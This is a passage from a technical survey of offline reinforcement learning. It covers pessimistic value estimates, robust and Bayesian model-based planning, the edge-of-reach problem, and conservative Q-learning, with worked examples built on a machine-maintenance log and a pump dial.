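SAC-AdaEnt clearly improves results on the quadrotor, but the vehicle results vary too much to be sure of an improvement. Automatic temperature adjustment helped with the vehicle but not with the quadrotor, because it applies the same temperature in every state. Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly would be unrealistic with many action dimensions.

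Entropy helped in three other tasks, including Hopper, where SAC did better than PPO. In Hopper, entropy led the robot to lean forward, a risky move that looked worse at that stage of training but later allowed higher rewards. Here entropy helped by encouraging exploration, which has little to do with correcting value estimates.

In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) address related weaknesses in SAC-style methods. They train separate critics for reward and future entropy, so changes in temperature no longer disturb the reward estimates. They also set a target for the policy's total entropy over time instead of its entropy at each step, which lets the agent act precisely in some states and randomly in others. On a simulated humanoid, their method averaged a return of 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the method it extends.

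Zhan and colleagues set a much stricter entropy target by hand for the humanoid and a two-legged walker, which fall over easily if they act too randomly. This fits the analysis of precision tasks, but someone has to recognise such a task in advance. Their policy also still maximises reward plus weighted future entropy, so a branch where any action works keeps its advantage unless the temperature is low enough.

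## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An entropy bonus or a KL penalty towards the uniform policy is equally strong whether an action has two records or two thousand. Pessimistic methods instead subtract a larger margin from value estimates supported by fewer records, so a high estimate based on little data is no longer enough for an action to be chosen.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Chen and colleagues describe the standard version for a table of values. The agent works in four steps:

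1. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting, as in certainty equivalence. If it does not know the rewards, it averages the observed ones.
2. It gives each state-action pair a margin b(s, a), which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, n. A pair with no records gets the largest possible margin, about 1/(1 − γ).
3. Starting from zero, it applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, subtracting the margin each time.
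4. When the values settle, it takes the action with the highest value in each state.

With P̂ for the observed frequencies, the update in the third step is

Q(s, a) = max{ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′) − b(s, a), 0 }

Rewards here are never negative, so the outer maximum only stops an estimate from falling below the lowest possible return. With the penalty, bootstrapping spreads lower estimates as well as errors, because a penalty subtracted at one state also lowers the estimates of the states that lead to it.

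On the machine's 62-hour log, a margin of 1/√n gives these results:

| Pair | Records | Margin | Estimate without margins | Estimate with margins | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 50 | 0.14 | 10 | 6.79 | 8.47 |
| Worn, run | 2 | 0.71 | 10 | 5.51 | 4.43 |
| Worn, service | 10 | 0.32 | 9 | 5.80 | 7.63 |

The agent now services a worn machine, which is the best policy. Its model still contains no breakdowns, but unlike the planner with the uniform prior, it did not need to be given the information that a broken machine stays broken. Its estimate for running a worn machine is still too high, at 5.51 instead of 4.43, but the margins are large enough to rank servicing above running.

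Any margin between about 0.45/√n and 4.2/√n leads to the same policy, but a margin with a formal guarantee is much larger. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The value of the next state lies between 0 and 10, so a guarantee that holds for all three pairs with 95% probability requires a margin of about 13/√n. Even the pair with 50 records has a margin of 1.8, more than the reward of 1. Every estimate falls to zero, so the estimates no longer favour any action.

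*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls Hoeffding margins overly pessimistic, because they use only the range of possible values. Bernstein margins also use the variance of the next state's value in the records. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Chen and colleagues give the form

√(variance/n) + 1/((1 − γ)n)

The second term matters when the records happen to agree. A worn machine stayed worn both times the operators ran it, so the observed variance is zero, and a margin based on variance alone would also be zero. The second term adds 10/2 = 5 for running a worn machine and 10/10 = 1 for servicing it, which is enough to make the agent service it.

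### How a lower bound differs from shrinkage

In the 1,000-arm bandit of Buckman and colleagues, a few lucky arms with a single pull looked better than the good arm with 10,000. For all 1,000 lower bounds to hold together with 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1,000/0.05)/(2n)), or 2.23/√n. The table compares the resulting bounds with a uniform prior that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each arm:

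| Arm | Average payout | With uniform prior | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pulls, 99% successful | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| One pull, successful | 1 | 0.67 | −1.23 |
| One pull, unsuccessful | 0 | 0.33 | −2.23 |

With either correction, the agent chooses the good arm. But suppose the well-tested arm pays out only half the time, which is still fifty times as often as the others. The uniform prior leaves its estimate at 0.50, so the agent chooses a lucky arm estimated at 0.67 and gets 0.01 on average. A stronger prior does not help, because with m imaginary pulls, half of them successful, the lucky arm's estimate is (1 + m/2)/(1 + m), which is above one half for every m. The pessimistic agent still chooses correctly, because the lower bound for the well-tested arm is 0.48, far above the bound for any arm with one pull.

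Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. The prior lifts an arm that failed on its only pull from 0 to 0.33, which would put it ahead of a well-tested arm that pays out 30% of the time. Rathnam and colleagues note that their model-free pair-specific weights can also raise estimates. Their method tends to regularise more where there are fewer records, but it is therefore not pessimistic, and the guarantees for pessimism do not apply to it.

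The uniform prior is right for a bandit whose arms have payout probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that bandit, an arm that succeeded on its only pull would pay out two thirds of the time on average, so it would be right to choose it over an arm with a known payout probability of 0.50. The pessimistic agent would pass up the first arm until that arm had succeeded at least 19 times in a row. The lower bound does not depend on a guess about typical arms, but it makes the agent slow to use a good arm with few records.

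### Why coverage of one good policy is enough

The guarantee for a bandit takes only a few steps. Write r for an arm's true average payout, r̂ for its observed average and b for its margin. Let a* be the best arm and â the arm with the highest lower bound. If every observed average is within its margin of the truth, then

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*) = [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*) ≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*) ≤ r(â) + 2b(a*)

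The second inequality holds because the agent chose the arm with the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best arm, about 0.045 in the original bandit, however poorly the data cover the other 999 arms. In Buckman and colleagues' earlier bound, the loss also depended on the largest overestimate for any policy. That term disappears when every estimate is a valid lower bound. Subtracting the same large number from every arm's estimate would also produce valid lower bounds, but it would not change the agent's choice.

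The coverage ratio from the machine example compares where the best policy spends its time with where the data lie. It is called the single-policy concentrability coefficient, C*, and Rashidinejad and colleagues introduced it in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). In a bandit, the best policy always pulls the best arm, so C* is 1 divided by that arm's share of the pulls in the data. For the 1,000-arm bandit this is 10,999/10,000, or 1.10.

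Chen and colleagues state the bandit guarantee in terms of this coefficient. With A arms and N records, and provided N is not too small compared with C*, the loss is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

4 · √(C* · ln(4A/δ) / N)

For the bandit this gives 0.13, a cruder figure than 0.045. The number of arms appears only inside the logarithm. If the best arm had received 1% of the pulls instead of 91%, C* would be 100, and the same guarantee would require about 90 times as many records. The agent does not need to know C*. An agent that picks the arm with the highest average has no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues give an example with two arms, one of them tried only once, in which this agent's expected loss stays above 0.075 however many records the better arm has.

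Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to problems with many states. They separate two main sources of loss. The first, "spurious correlation", arises when the agent chooses a poor policy because it looks good by chance. The second, "intrinsic uncertainty", comes from too little data about the best policy. If each margin is at least as large as the error in the corresponding Bellman update, pessimism eliminates the first source, and the remaining loss is at most twice the sum of the margins for the steps the best policy would take.

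No method can eliminate the second source. For decision problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on theirs in the worst case by more than factors of the number of features and the horizon. They assume only that the data come from the environment in question, regardless of how the actions were chosen.

The sharpest result for tables comes from *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. With Bernstein margins, the number of records that guarantees a loss of at most ε is, up to constants and logarithms,

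S · C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of states. Chen and colleagues' 2026 account includes a matching lower bound, so no method can need substantially fewer records in the worst case. An agent that samples every pair equally from a simulator needs the same number with C* replaced by the number of actions. When the data cover the best policy well, the number of alternative actions therefore hardly matters. Rashidinejad and colleagues' earlier analysis required more data, partly because it used Hoeffding margins and assumed new records for every sweep.

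For the machine, C* is 1.05, so tolerating a loss of 1 requires about 3 × 1.05 × 1,000 = 3,150 records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The log has only 62, so the theory does not explain why the pessimistic planner succeeded on it. If only one record showed the operators servicing a worn machine, C* would be 9.5 and the requirement nine times as large. If none did, C* would be infinite. Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

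### Limits when a function replaces the table

With a neural critic, one record changes the estimates for many states, so a state-action pair's count no longer measures how uncertain its value is. A theoretical alternative from Xie and colleagues (2021) doesn't use separate margins. As Rathnam and colleagues describe it, the method considers every value function that approximately satisfies the Bellman equation on the data. For each policy, it takes the function that gives the starting state the lowest value, then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. The main guarantee requires searching all policies and all plausible functions, which is impractical, but a simplified version works efficiently with linear functions.

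Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that good coverage of the best policy is not always enough when the agent approximates the best Q-values directly. Their counterexample holds even though the agent has a list of candidate functions that includes the true one, and even though applying the Bellman update to any candidate gives a function on the list.

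In the example, the agent first chooses between two actions. One has a slightly higher average reward, by Δ, and leads to a random state in a large group B. The other leads to a random state in a large group A. Every state in group B leads to a final state where the logged action gives a reward of 1. Every state in group A leads to a different final state where one of two other actions gives a reward of 1, but the log contains neither of them, so the agent would have to guess.

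All the states in both groups have a value of 1, so the candidate functions do not reveal which group a state belongs to. To find out, the agent can compare the first rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. It can also look for an intermediate state that appears both in a record that enters it and in one that leaves it, which takes about √S records. With Δ = 0.01 and a million states, the two methods take about 10,000 and 1,000 records, even though C* is at most 2 and there are only four candidate functions. The first number grows without limit as Δ shrinks, and the second as the number of states rises. Even near-complete knowledge of the value function may therefore not be enough to identify which policy is safe.

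Liu and colleagues also identify extra conditions that make learning possible, namely that the best action is clearly better than the second best, or that the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy. With the penalty, they reduce the number of records needed from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated loss, so halving ε requires four times as much data instead of sixteen times. This loss includes the penalty, so the guarantee is not about reward alone. They also provide the first sample-size analysis of conservative Q-learning, a widely used deep method, with function approximation. Steier considers the problem poorly understood when the true function is not among the candidates.

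### The gridworld and MinAtar experiments

Buckman and colleagues compared two kinds of pessimism with two simpler methods, and their theory predicts a different weakness for each:

| Method | How it chooses | Predicted weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies the action frequencies in the data | Only as good as the behaviour policy |
| Certainty equivalence | Takes the estimated model as true | Fails when a nearly deterministic policy collected the data |
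| Uncertainty-aware pessimism | Subtracts a margin based on counts | Needs data on the states that good policies visit |
| Proximal pessimism | Penalises distance from the action frequencies in the data | Can miss the best policy even with unlimited data |

They first used an eight-by-eight grid with four moves, where each step had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. In one test, the agents had 2,000 transitions, and the behaviour policy ranged from random to optimal. In another, the behaviour policy took random actions half the time, and the dataset grew from one transition to 200,000. Over 1,000 trials, the results followed the predictions. Uncertainty-aware pessimism also approached the optimum as data accumulated, while proximal pessimism did not. But the researchers chose the strength of both penalties by manual search, and someone with only a fixed log could not test the resulting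 policies.

The proximal method stops short of the best policy because its penalty does not depend on the amount of data. Suppose the machine's operators keep running a worn machine in one sixth of cases, and the log grows until the agent's estimate of every probability is exact. Moving all of that probability from running to servicing raises the value by 3.04 per unit moved. If the penalty per unit exceeds 3.04, the agent copies the operators forever and obtains 7.70 from a good machine instead of 8.47. A margin based on counts would shrink to zero as the log grew. One could also weaken the proximal penalty as data accumulate, but Buckman and colleagues point out that this generally requires a measure of uncertainty, and an agent with such a measure could use the uncertainty-aware method instead.

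They nevertheless used the proximal method for neural networks because they knew of no reliable way to compute the required margins for a network. The second set of experiments therefore tested only imitation, certainty equivalence and proximal pessimism, on four games from MinAtar, a suite of simplified Atari games. Each dataset had 500,000 transitions, and the behaviour policies ranged from nearly optimal to random.

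Certainty equivalence did well with exploratory data and badly with data from a nearly optimal policy, while imitation did better as the behaviour policy improved. The proximal agent learned good policies from exploratory data, imitated a nearly optimal policy when it had one, and in many cases did better than both alternatives. The exception was Freeway, where it stayed close to imitation even though certainty equivalence was nearly optimal when the behaviour policy was moderately random. Buckman and colleagues tuned the settings only on the game Breakout, so the penalty may have been too strong for Freeway, but they did not test this. Each result is an average of only three trials.

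### The minimax objection

A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a smaller worst-case loss. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that in a bandit with fixed pull counts, this standard does not favour pessimism. They score each arm by its average reward plus c/√n, where n is the arm's number of pulls. A negative c gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the plain average, and a positive c gives an upper confidence bound, which favours arms with few pulls. Every c within the usual confidence margin, positive or negative, is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. The worst-case loss depends mainly on the arm with the fewest pulls.

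Suppose one arm has 10,000 pulls and pays out half the time, while another has a single pull. If the second arm's true payout rate is 0.1, the pessimistic agent avoids it and the optimistic agent loses 0.4. If the rate is 0.9, the pessimistic agent loses 0.4 and the optimistic agent loses nothing, so their worst cases are equally bad. An agent that chooses the arm with the higher observed average loses only 0.04 on average in either case, because the single pull misleads it one time in ten. With 999 such arms instead of one, as in the original bandit, at least one will almost always mislead it.

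Nor can any method be best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that if a method is optimal in one environment, there is another where its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than the best possible. Their bounds suggest when each rule works well:

- the lower bound needs many records of at least one good arm;
- the upper bound needs many records of every arm worse than some good arm;
- the plain average needs both.

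The first condition is usually the easiest to meet. Suppose chance decides which arms have unlimited records and which have only one record. With ten arms, five of them well tested, the lower-bound rule has a better guarantee than the upper-bound rule at least 99.6% of the time, but with two arms the figure is only 50%. This calculation compares guarantees instead of actual losses. In simulations with 100 arms, the lower-bound rule did best when the behaviour policy mostly pulled a good arm, and the upper-bound rule did best when that policy seldom pulled the good arms.

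To justify pessimism, Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted minimax standard, which judges the loss on each problem relative to how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value from the data. In the two-arm example, missing the best arm counts for little if that arm has one pull, because its value is very hard to estimate, but counts for much more if it has 10,000 pulls. By this standard, pessimism is optimal. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with many states. In its analysis, pessimism needs as many samples as certainty equivalence and has an advantage only under the weighted standard.

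The optimality results based on C* do not contradict this. They compare methods only on problems where C* is below some limit. In the two-arm example, C* is almost exactly 1 if the well-tested arm is better and 10,001 if the other arm is better, so a low limit excludes the case in which pessimism does badly. That exclusion is reasonable if the data come from competent operators, but not if they come from operators who avoided the best action.

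## Planning in a pessimistic model

Subtracting a count-based margin lowers a value estimate without specifying what might go wrong. A planner can instead be pessimistic about the model, by considering every set of transition probabilities that is plausible given the data and choosing the policy that does best under the worst of them. Researchers call this problem a robust Markov decision process, and the set of plausible models its uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea back to 1973. The most widely used form comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

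### One robust backup

In that form, each state-action pair has its own set of plausible probabilities, and the Bellman update uses the worst member of the set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over plausible p of Σ p(s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

The machine's 62-hour log contains no breakdowns. Suppose the planner considers a breakdown chance plausible if a record without breakdowns would still occur at least one time in twenty, and divides the remaining probability in the logged proportions. Running a worn machine has two records, so its breakdown chance could be as high as 0.78. The counted model valued a good or worn machine at 10 and a broken one at 0. One robust backup from those values gives about 1 + 0.9 × 0.22 × 10 = 3.0 for running a worn machine. Repeating the backup until the values settle gives the fifth column:

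| Pair | Records | Highest plausible breakdown chance | After one backup | Settled value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 50 | 0.06 | 9.5 | 4.79 | 8.47 |
| Worn, run | 2 | 0.78 | 3.0 | 1.64 | 4.43 |
| Worn, service | 10 | 0.26 | 6.7 | 3.19 | 7.63 |

After one backup, servicing a worn machine already has the higher estimated value, and the final policy is the best one. This result does not require data showing that a broken machine stays broken. With no records of that state, the pessimistic model assumes the worst plausible case, which is that the machine never recovers.

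As with a count-based margin, fewer records mean a larger reduction, but the reduction here also depends on how much value a possible breakdown would destroy. The true machine lies inside the uncertainty set, so none of the settled values is too high. They are very low, however, partly because they are calculated as if one service in four wrecks the machine, although all ten services in the log succeeded.

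### A separate worst case for every state

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the worst case for one state, or one state-action pair, doesn't restrict the worst case for the others. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits the 2005 papers with the version in which every state-action pair is independent. A looser version, from 2013, allows links between the actions in one state but not between states. In that version, the best policy may have to randomise its actions.

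Rectangularity makes planning tractable because the planner can find each minimum separately. The minimisation can be viewed as an adversary choosing the transition probabilities state by state. For any fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the rewards negated, which value iteration can solve.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses a map of towns and roads. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but its choices in different towns are linked because the probabilities of arriving in any town must add up to 1. The adversary keeps the return low by delaying each homecoming. The lowest conceivable return requires a delay of as many steps as there are towns, which is possible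 only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient general method.

The drawback of rectangularity is that the planner guards against problems that could never occur together. Suppose a job consists of a cold start and a hot run, and the machine's oil is either too thick, which ruins 40% of cold starts, or too thin, which ruins 40% of hot runs. The job succeeds 60% of the time in either case. A rectangular set also includes a machine with both faults, where the job succeeds only 36% of the time. A robust planner would therefore choose a safe alternative worth half as much as a finished job, even though attempting the job is better in both real cases.

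*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that rectangular sets can be very conservative when transitions in different states depend on common factors, as they do in many applications. One proposed compromise is to build all the transition probabilities from a few shared, uncertain factors. Grand-Clément shows that planning with such sets is tractable if rewards do not depend on the next state. But the backup is then the same as for the corresponding rectangular set, so the shared factors do not make the plan less cautious.

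### MOPO, MOReL and RAMBO

Robots have continuous states, so a planner cannot list the plausible probabilities for each one. Deep methods learn a model instead and make it pessimistic. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure that most of them share:

1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on the dataset to predict the next state and reward.
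2. Starting from recorded states, let the current policy act for a few steps in the learned model. Each imagined sequence is called a rollout.
3. Train the policy and the critic on a mixture of imagined and recorded transitions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new policy.

Rollouts are short because prediction errors accumulate. Even so, this basic procedure usually fails, and its value estimates explode. Researchers blamed model errors, which the policy learns to exploit, and proposed several remedies.

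MOPO (2020) subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. If the penalty weight is 2, a step with a reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.3 counts as 0.4. The agent may still cross an uncertain region if there is enough reward beyond it. MOReL (2020) instead uses a threshold. If the networks disagree by more than this threshold, the imagined episode moves to an absorbing state, which has a low reward and no way out.

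RAMBO (2022) trains the model and the policy as opponents instead of estimating uncertainty. It trains the policy to raise its return, and the model to lower that return while staying close to the recorded transitions. Of the three methods, RAMBO is the closest to a robust Markov decision process, though MOPO's penalty can also be read as a softer form of worst-case planning.

How well the penalty works depends on how uncertainty is measured. According to *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), MOPO uses the largest amount of random noise that any network in the ensemble predicts, and MOReL uses the largest difference between two networks' average predictions. Even with unlimited data on worn machines, MOPO would still penalise running one, because breakdowns are random and predicted noise measures that randomness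 rather than epistemic uncertainty. With only the two lucky records in the log, every network might confidently predict that a worn machine stays worn, and both penalties would then be close to zero where the agent needs them.

Luis and colleagues instead estimate how much the value itself varies across plausible models. In their equation, which resembles the Bellman equation, a state's uncertainty is a local term plus the discounted uncertainty of the states that follow, so it includes uncertainty about distant consequences. The result is exact only if the uncertainties about different state-action pairs are independent and no episode visits a state twice. One setting determines whether the algorithm seeks uncertainty to explore or avoids it when learning offline.

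The usual test for these methods is D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets. Its locomotion part has 12 datasets from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (December 2025) lists average scores of 70.3 for MOPO and 68.9 for RAMBO. Neither is consistently better. RAMBO scores 96.6 to MOPO's 62.8 on medium-quality data from the Hopper robot, but MOPO scores 112.9 to RAMBO's 68.3 on a mixture of medium and expert data from a two-legged walker. Later methods average higher in the same comparison, with 80.0 for MOBILE, a penalty method from 2023, and 83.6 for VIPO, the 2025 method that ranks first. Plain imitation averages 36.5 in the results of Sims and colleagues.

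All these figures probably flatter the methods, since researchers commonly tune the settings by running the finished policies in the true environment.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If model errors cause the failures, a perfect model should cure them. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. The uncertainty penalties then fall to zero, so all the penalty methods become the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE with RAVL, a method that Sims and colleagues propose, using average scores over three datasets per robot:

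| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With perfect predictions, the penalty method's performance collapsed on two of the three robots. The only remaining difference from ordinary online learning was that the agent trained on short rollouts from recorded states instead of full episodes.

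Suppose a dataset covers positions 0 to 2 of a corridor, and the agent can move one position per step. In three-step rollouts, the agent can reach position 5 only by starting at 2 and moving right every time, so it always arrives on the last step. The training data therefore contain transitions into position 5 but none out of it. The critic uses its estimate for position 5 to compute the target for position 4, but has no data to correct that estimate. If the estimate is 50, γ = 0.9 and there are no rewards along the way, position 4 gets a value of 45 and position 3 a value of 40.5, and the policy learns to move right.

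Sims and colleagues call position 5 an "edge-of-reach" state, meaning that rollouts can reach it on their last step but never earlier, under any policy. Such a state poses the same problem as untried actions in a fixed dataset, except that the agent can't try any action from the state, however many rollouts of the same length it collects.

An experiment on a simple two-dimensional task confirmed the mechanism. The agent trained with the true dynamics, but on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Its performance improved at first, but then the policy began to aim for edge-of-reach states, the value estimates grew without limit, and performance collapsed. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled, the agent learned the task.

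On D4RL, the rewards predicted by the learned model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. The predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the exploding value estimates.

RAVL drops the penalty on the model and computes its targets from the lowest estimate in an ensemble of critics, which tend to disagree about edge-of-reach states. Its average score on the 12 locomotion datasets is 77.3, slightly below MOBILE's. The older penalties correlate with this disagreement, probably because both increase with distance from the data. MOPO and its successors may therefore have worked partly because they happened to discourage the policy from visiting states whose value estimates were never corrected.

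Replacing the learned model with the true simulator shows that short rollouts alone can ruin learning, but it does not show how much of the original failure they caused. The change did little harm on HalfCheetah. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are unusually accurate on these benchmarks, so model error may matter more elsewhere. If it does, one could combine the two kinds of penalty. In practice, a more accurate model can make the agent worse, because it removes a penalty that was suppressing a different error.

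### Averaging over plausible models

A worst-case planner gives the same weight to a barely plausible disaster as to a likely one. A Bayesian planner instead weights each model by its probability given the data and maximises the average return, as in the epistemic POMDP. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to offline learning in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. They argue that pessimistic methods are sensitive to the exact degree of pessimism and can produce very poor policies.

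The best Bayesian policy generally needs memory, and an example from Grand-Clément shows how much memory can increase the return. At the starting state, one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward, and the agent then returns to the start. The agent does not know which action is rewarded. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory chooses at random every time and has an expected discounted return of 2.37. An agent that chooses at random once and uses the result to pick the rewarded action from then on gets 4.29, close to the maximum of 4.74.

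But robust planners usually also allow every mixture of the plausible models. One mixture makes both actions a fair coin toss, so the agent has nothing to learn. In that worst case, the adaptive policy is also worth only 2.37. Planning for the worst case can therefore remove the incentive to learn, while averaging over the two original models preserves it.

The 2025 work on long-horizon learning uses a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls per episode. The dataset covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always pulls that arm and collects about 50. Another agent could try the second arm ten times and keep pulling it only if it pays out more than five times. This agent collects about 90 if the second arm pays out 90% of the time. If the second arm pays out 10% of the time, it collects about 46, only about 4 less than the agent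 that always pulls the first arm.

NEUBAY, the paper's method for larger problems, trains 100 models, draws one at random for each rollout, and gives the policy a memory. It does not penalise uncertainty, but it stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

These rollouts are often hundreds of steps long, which reduces the edge-of-reach problem. The critic's estimate for the last state of an H-step rollout has a weight of γᴴ in the target. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. Lowering the stopping threshold so that rollouts ended sooner reduced the average locomotion score from 80.1 to 45.1 and then to 22.5, and the critics severely overestimated values. This agrees with the diagnosis of Sims and colleagues, although the models here were learned.

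The researchers compared NEUBAY with pessimistic methods on 33 datasets from four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion, with narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, a robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

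NEUBAY had a lower average in every group, but it set new records on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The comparison includes scores for Ghosh and colleagues' APE-V method on 11 of the D4RL locomotion datasets, where APE-V averages 72.7, compared with 71.0 for MOPO and 82.5 for NEUBAY.

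Adding a penalty to NEUBAY shows the effect of pessimism with everything else unchanged. A small penalty left the D4RL locomotion average almost the same, at 80.4, while the largest reduced it to 57.4. But on medium-quality Hopper data, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty strength varied between datasets. The researchers chose NEUBAY's main settings by testing in the true environment, as is usual for competing methods.

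The evidence that adaptation itself helps is mixed. In AntMaze, removing the policy's memory lowered the average on the four datasets with nonzero scores from 43.2 to 1.3. But removing it lowered the D4RL locomotion average only from 80.1 to 75.8 and raised the NeoRL average from 64.7 to 66.8, so much of NEUBAY's success in locomotion may come from long rollouts and a large ensemble.

Adaptation also requires that the agent can experiment without doing serious damage. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for training adaptive policies when they will continue to improve through interaction. A bandit agent can recover from ten bad pulls, but running a worn machine to learn how often it breaks may destroy the machine. A Bayesian planner accounts for that loss only as far as its models predict it, so it will run the machine if they all underestimate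 the chance of a breakdown. NEUBAY's developers suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty for safety-critical uses.

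## Pessimistic critics and policies held near the data

Most deep offline agents are model-free. They make the critic pessimistic, keep the policy close to the data, or do both, and they differ mainly in how they treat actions missing from the data. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) re-implements the best-known methods in a common notation, which makes their objectives easy to compare.

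In a simple example, an agent can set a pump's dial to low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1) speed. Each episode lasts one step, so an action's value is its reward. In a log of 100 records, the operators chose low speed 80 times and always earned 0.5, and medium 20 times and always earned 0.8. They never tried high speed, which would earn 0.1. The critic fits the records exactly but estimates 1.0 for high speed, so an agent without regularisation chooses high speed.

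### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training that lowers high values in general and raises the values of recorded actions. The most common version of conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions] + ½ · (squared Bellman error)

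averaged over the recorded states. The logarithm is the soft backup of a uniform prior over actions with β = 1, apart from a constant, so the highest values dominate it.

For a table of values in the pump example, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = average reward − α · (μ(a)/p(a) − 1)

where p(a) is the action's share of the log and μ(a) is its share of the sum of exp Q. With α = 0.1, the estimate for medium speed falls from 0.80 to 0.64, while the estimate for low speed rises from 0.50 to 0.54. High speed has p = 0, so the equation has no solution, and training lowers its value without limit. In a neural network, the length of training and the parameters shared with other actions limit the fall. The agent chooses medium speed, which is correct.

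If α exceeds 0.16, however, the agent prefers low speed, because medium speed is rarer in the log. A million records in the same proportions would give the same threshold, so a fixed α has the same weakness as proximal pessimism. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate.

For a large enough α, the theory guarantees only that the average value of the actions the policy takes is not overestimated. Individual common actions can still be overestimated, as the estimate of 0.54 for low speed shows. A version without the second term in the brackets extends the guarantee to every action, but its bound is much looser. The analysis assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, which is not true of high speed.

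### The lowest of several critics

SAC-N trains N critics on the same data from different random starting weights and uses the lowest of their estimates both to compute the targets and to improve the policy. The estimates tend to vary more where there are fewer records, so the minimum acts as an approximate lower confidence bound.

Suppose the critics' estimates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for medium speed and 0.3 for high speed. The lower of two estimates then averages 0.78 for medium speed and 0.83 for high speed, so the agent would usually still choose high speed. With ten critics, the lowest estimates average 0.74 and 0.54, so the agent would usually choose medium speed. Jackson and colleagues give 5 to 200 critics as the usual range for SAC-N.

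The method fails if the critics make the same mistake. If their estimates for high speed varied by only 0.05, the lowest of ten would average 0.92, and no practical number of critics would bring it below the estimate for medium speed. EDAC addresses this by penalising critics when a change in the action moves their estimates in the same direction as each other. The critics then disagree more about unfamiliar actions, so a smaller ensemble, usually 10 to 50, is enough. Because the penalty partly causes this disagreement, the disagreement does not directly measure how few records there are.

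*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the lower of two critics' estimates as a bound, calculated as their average minus half the absolute difference between them. It moves the action used in the target a short distance in the direction that raises this bound, and reduces that distance to zero over the course of training.

### Penalising departure from the recorded actions

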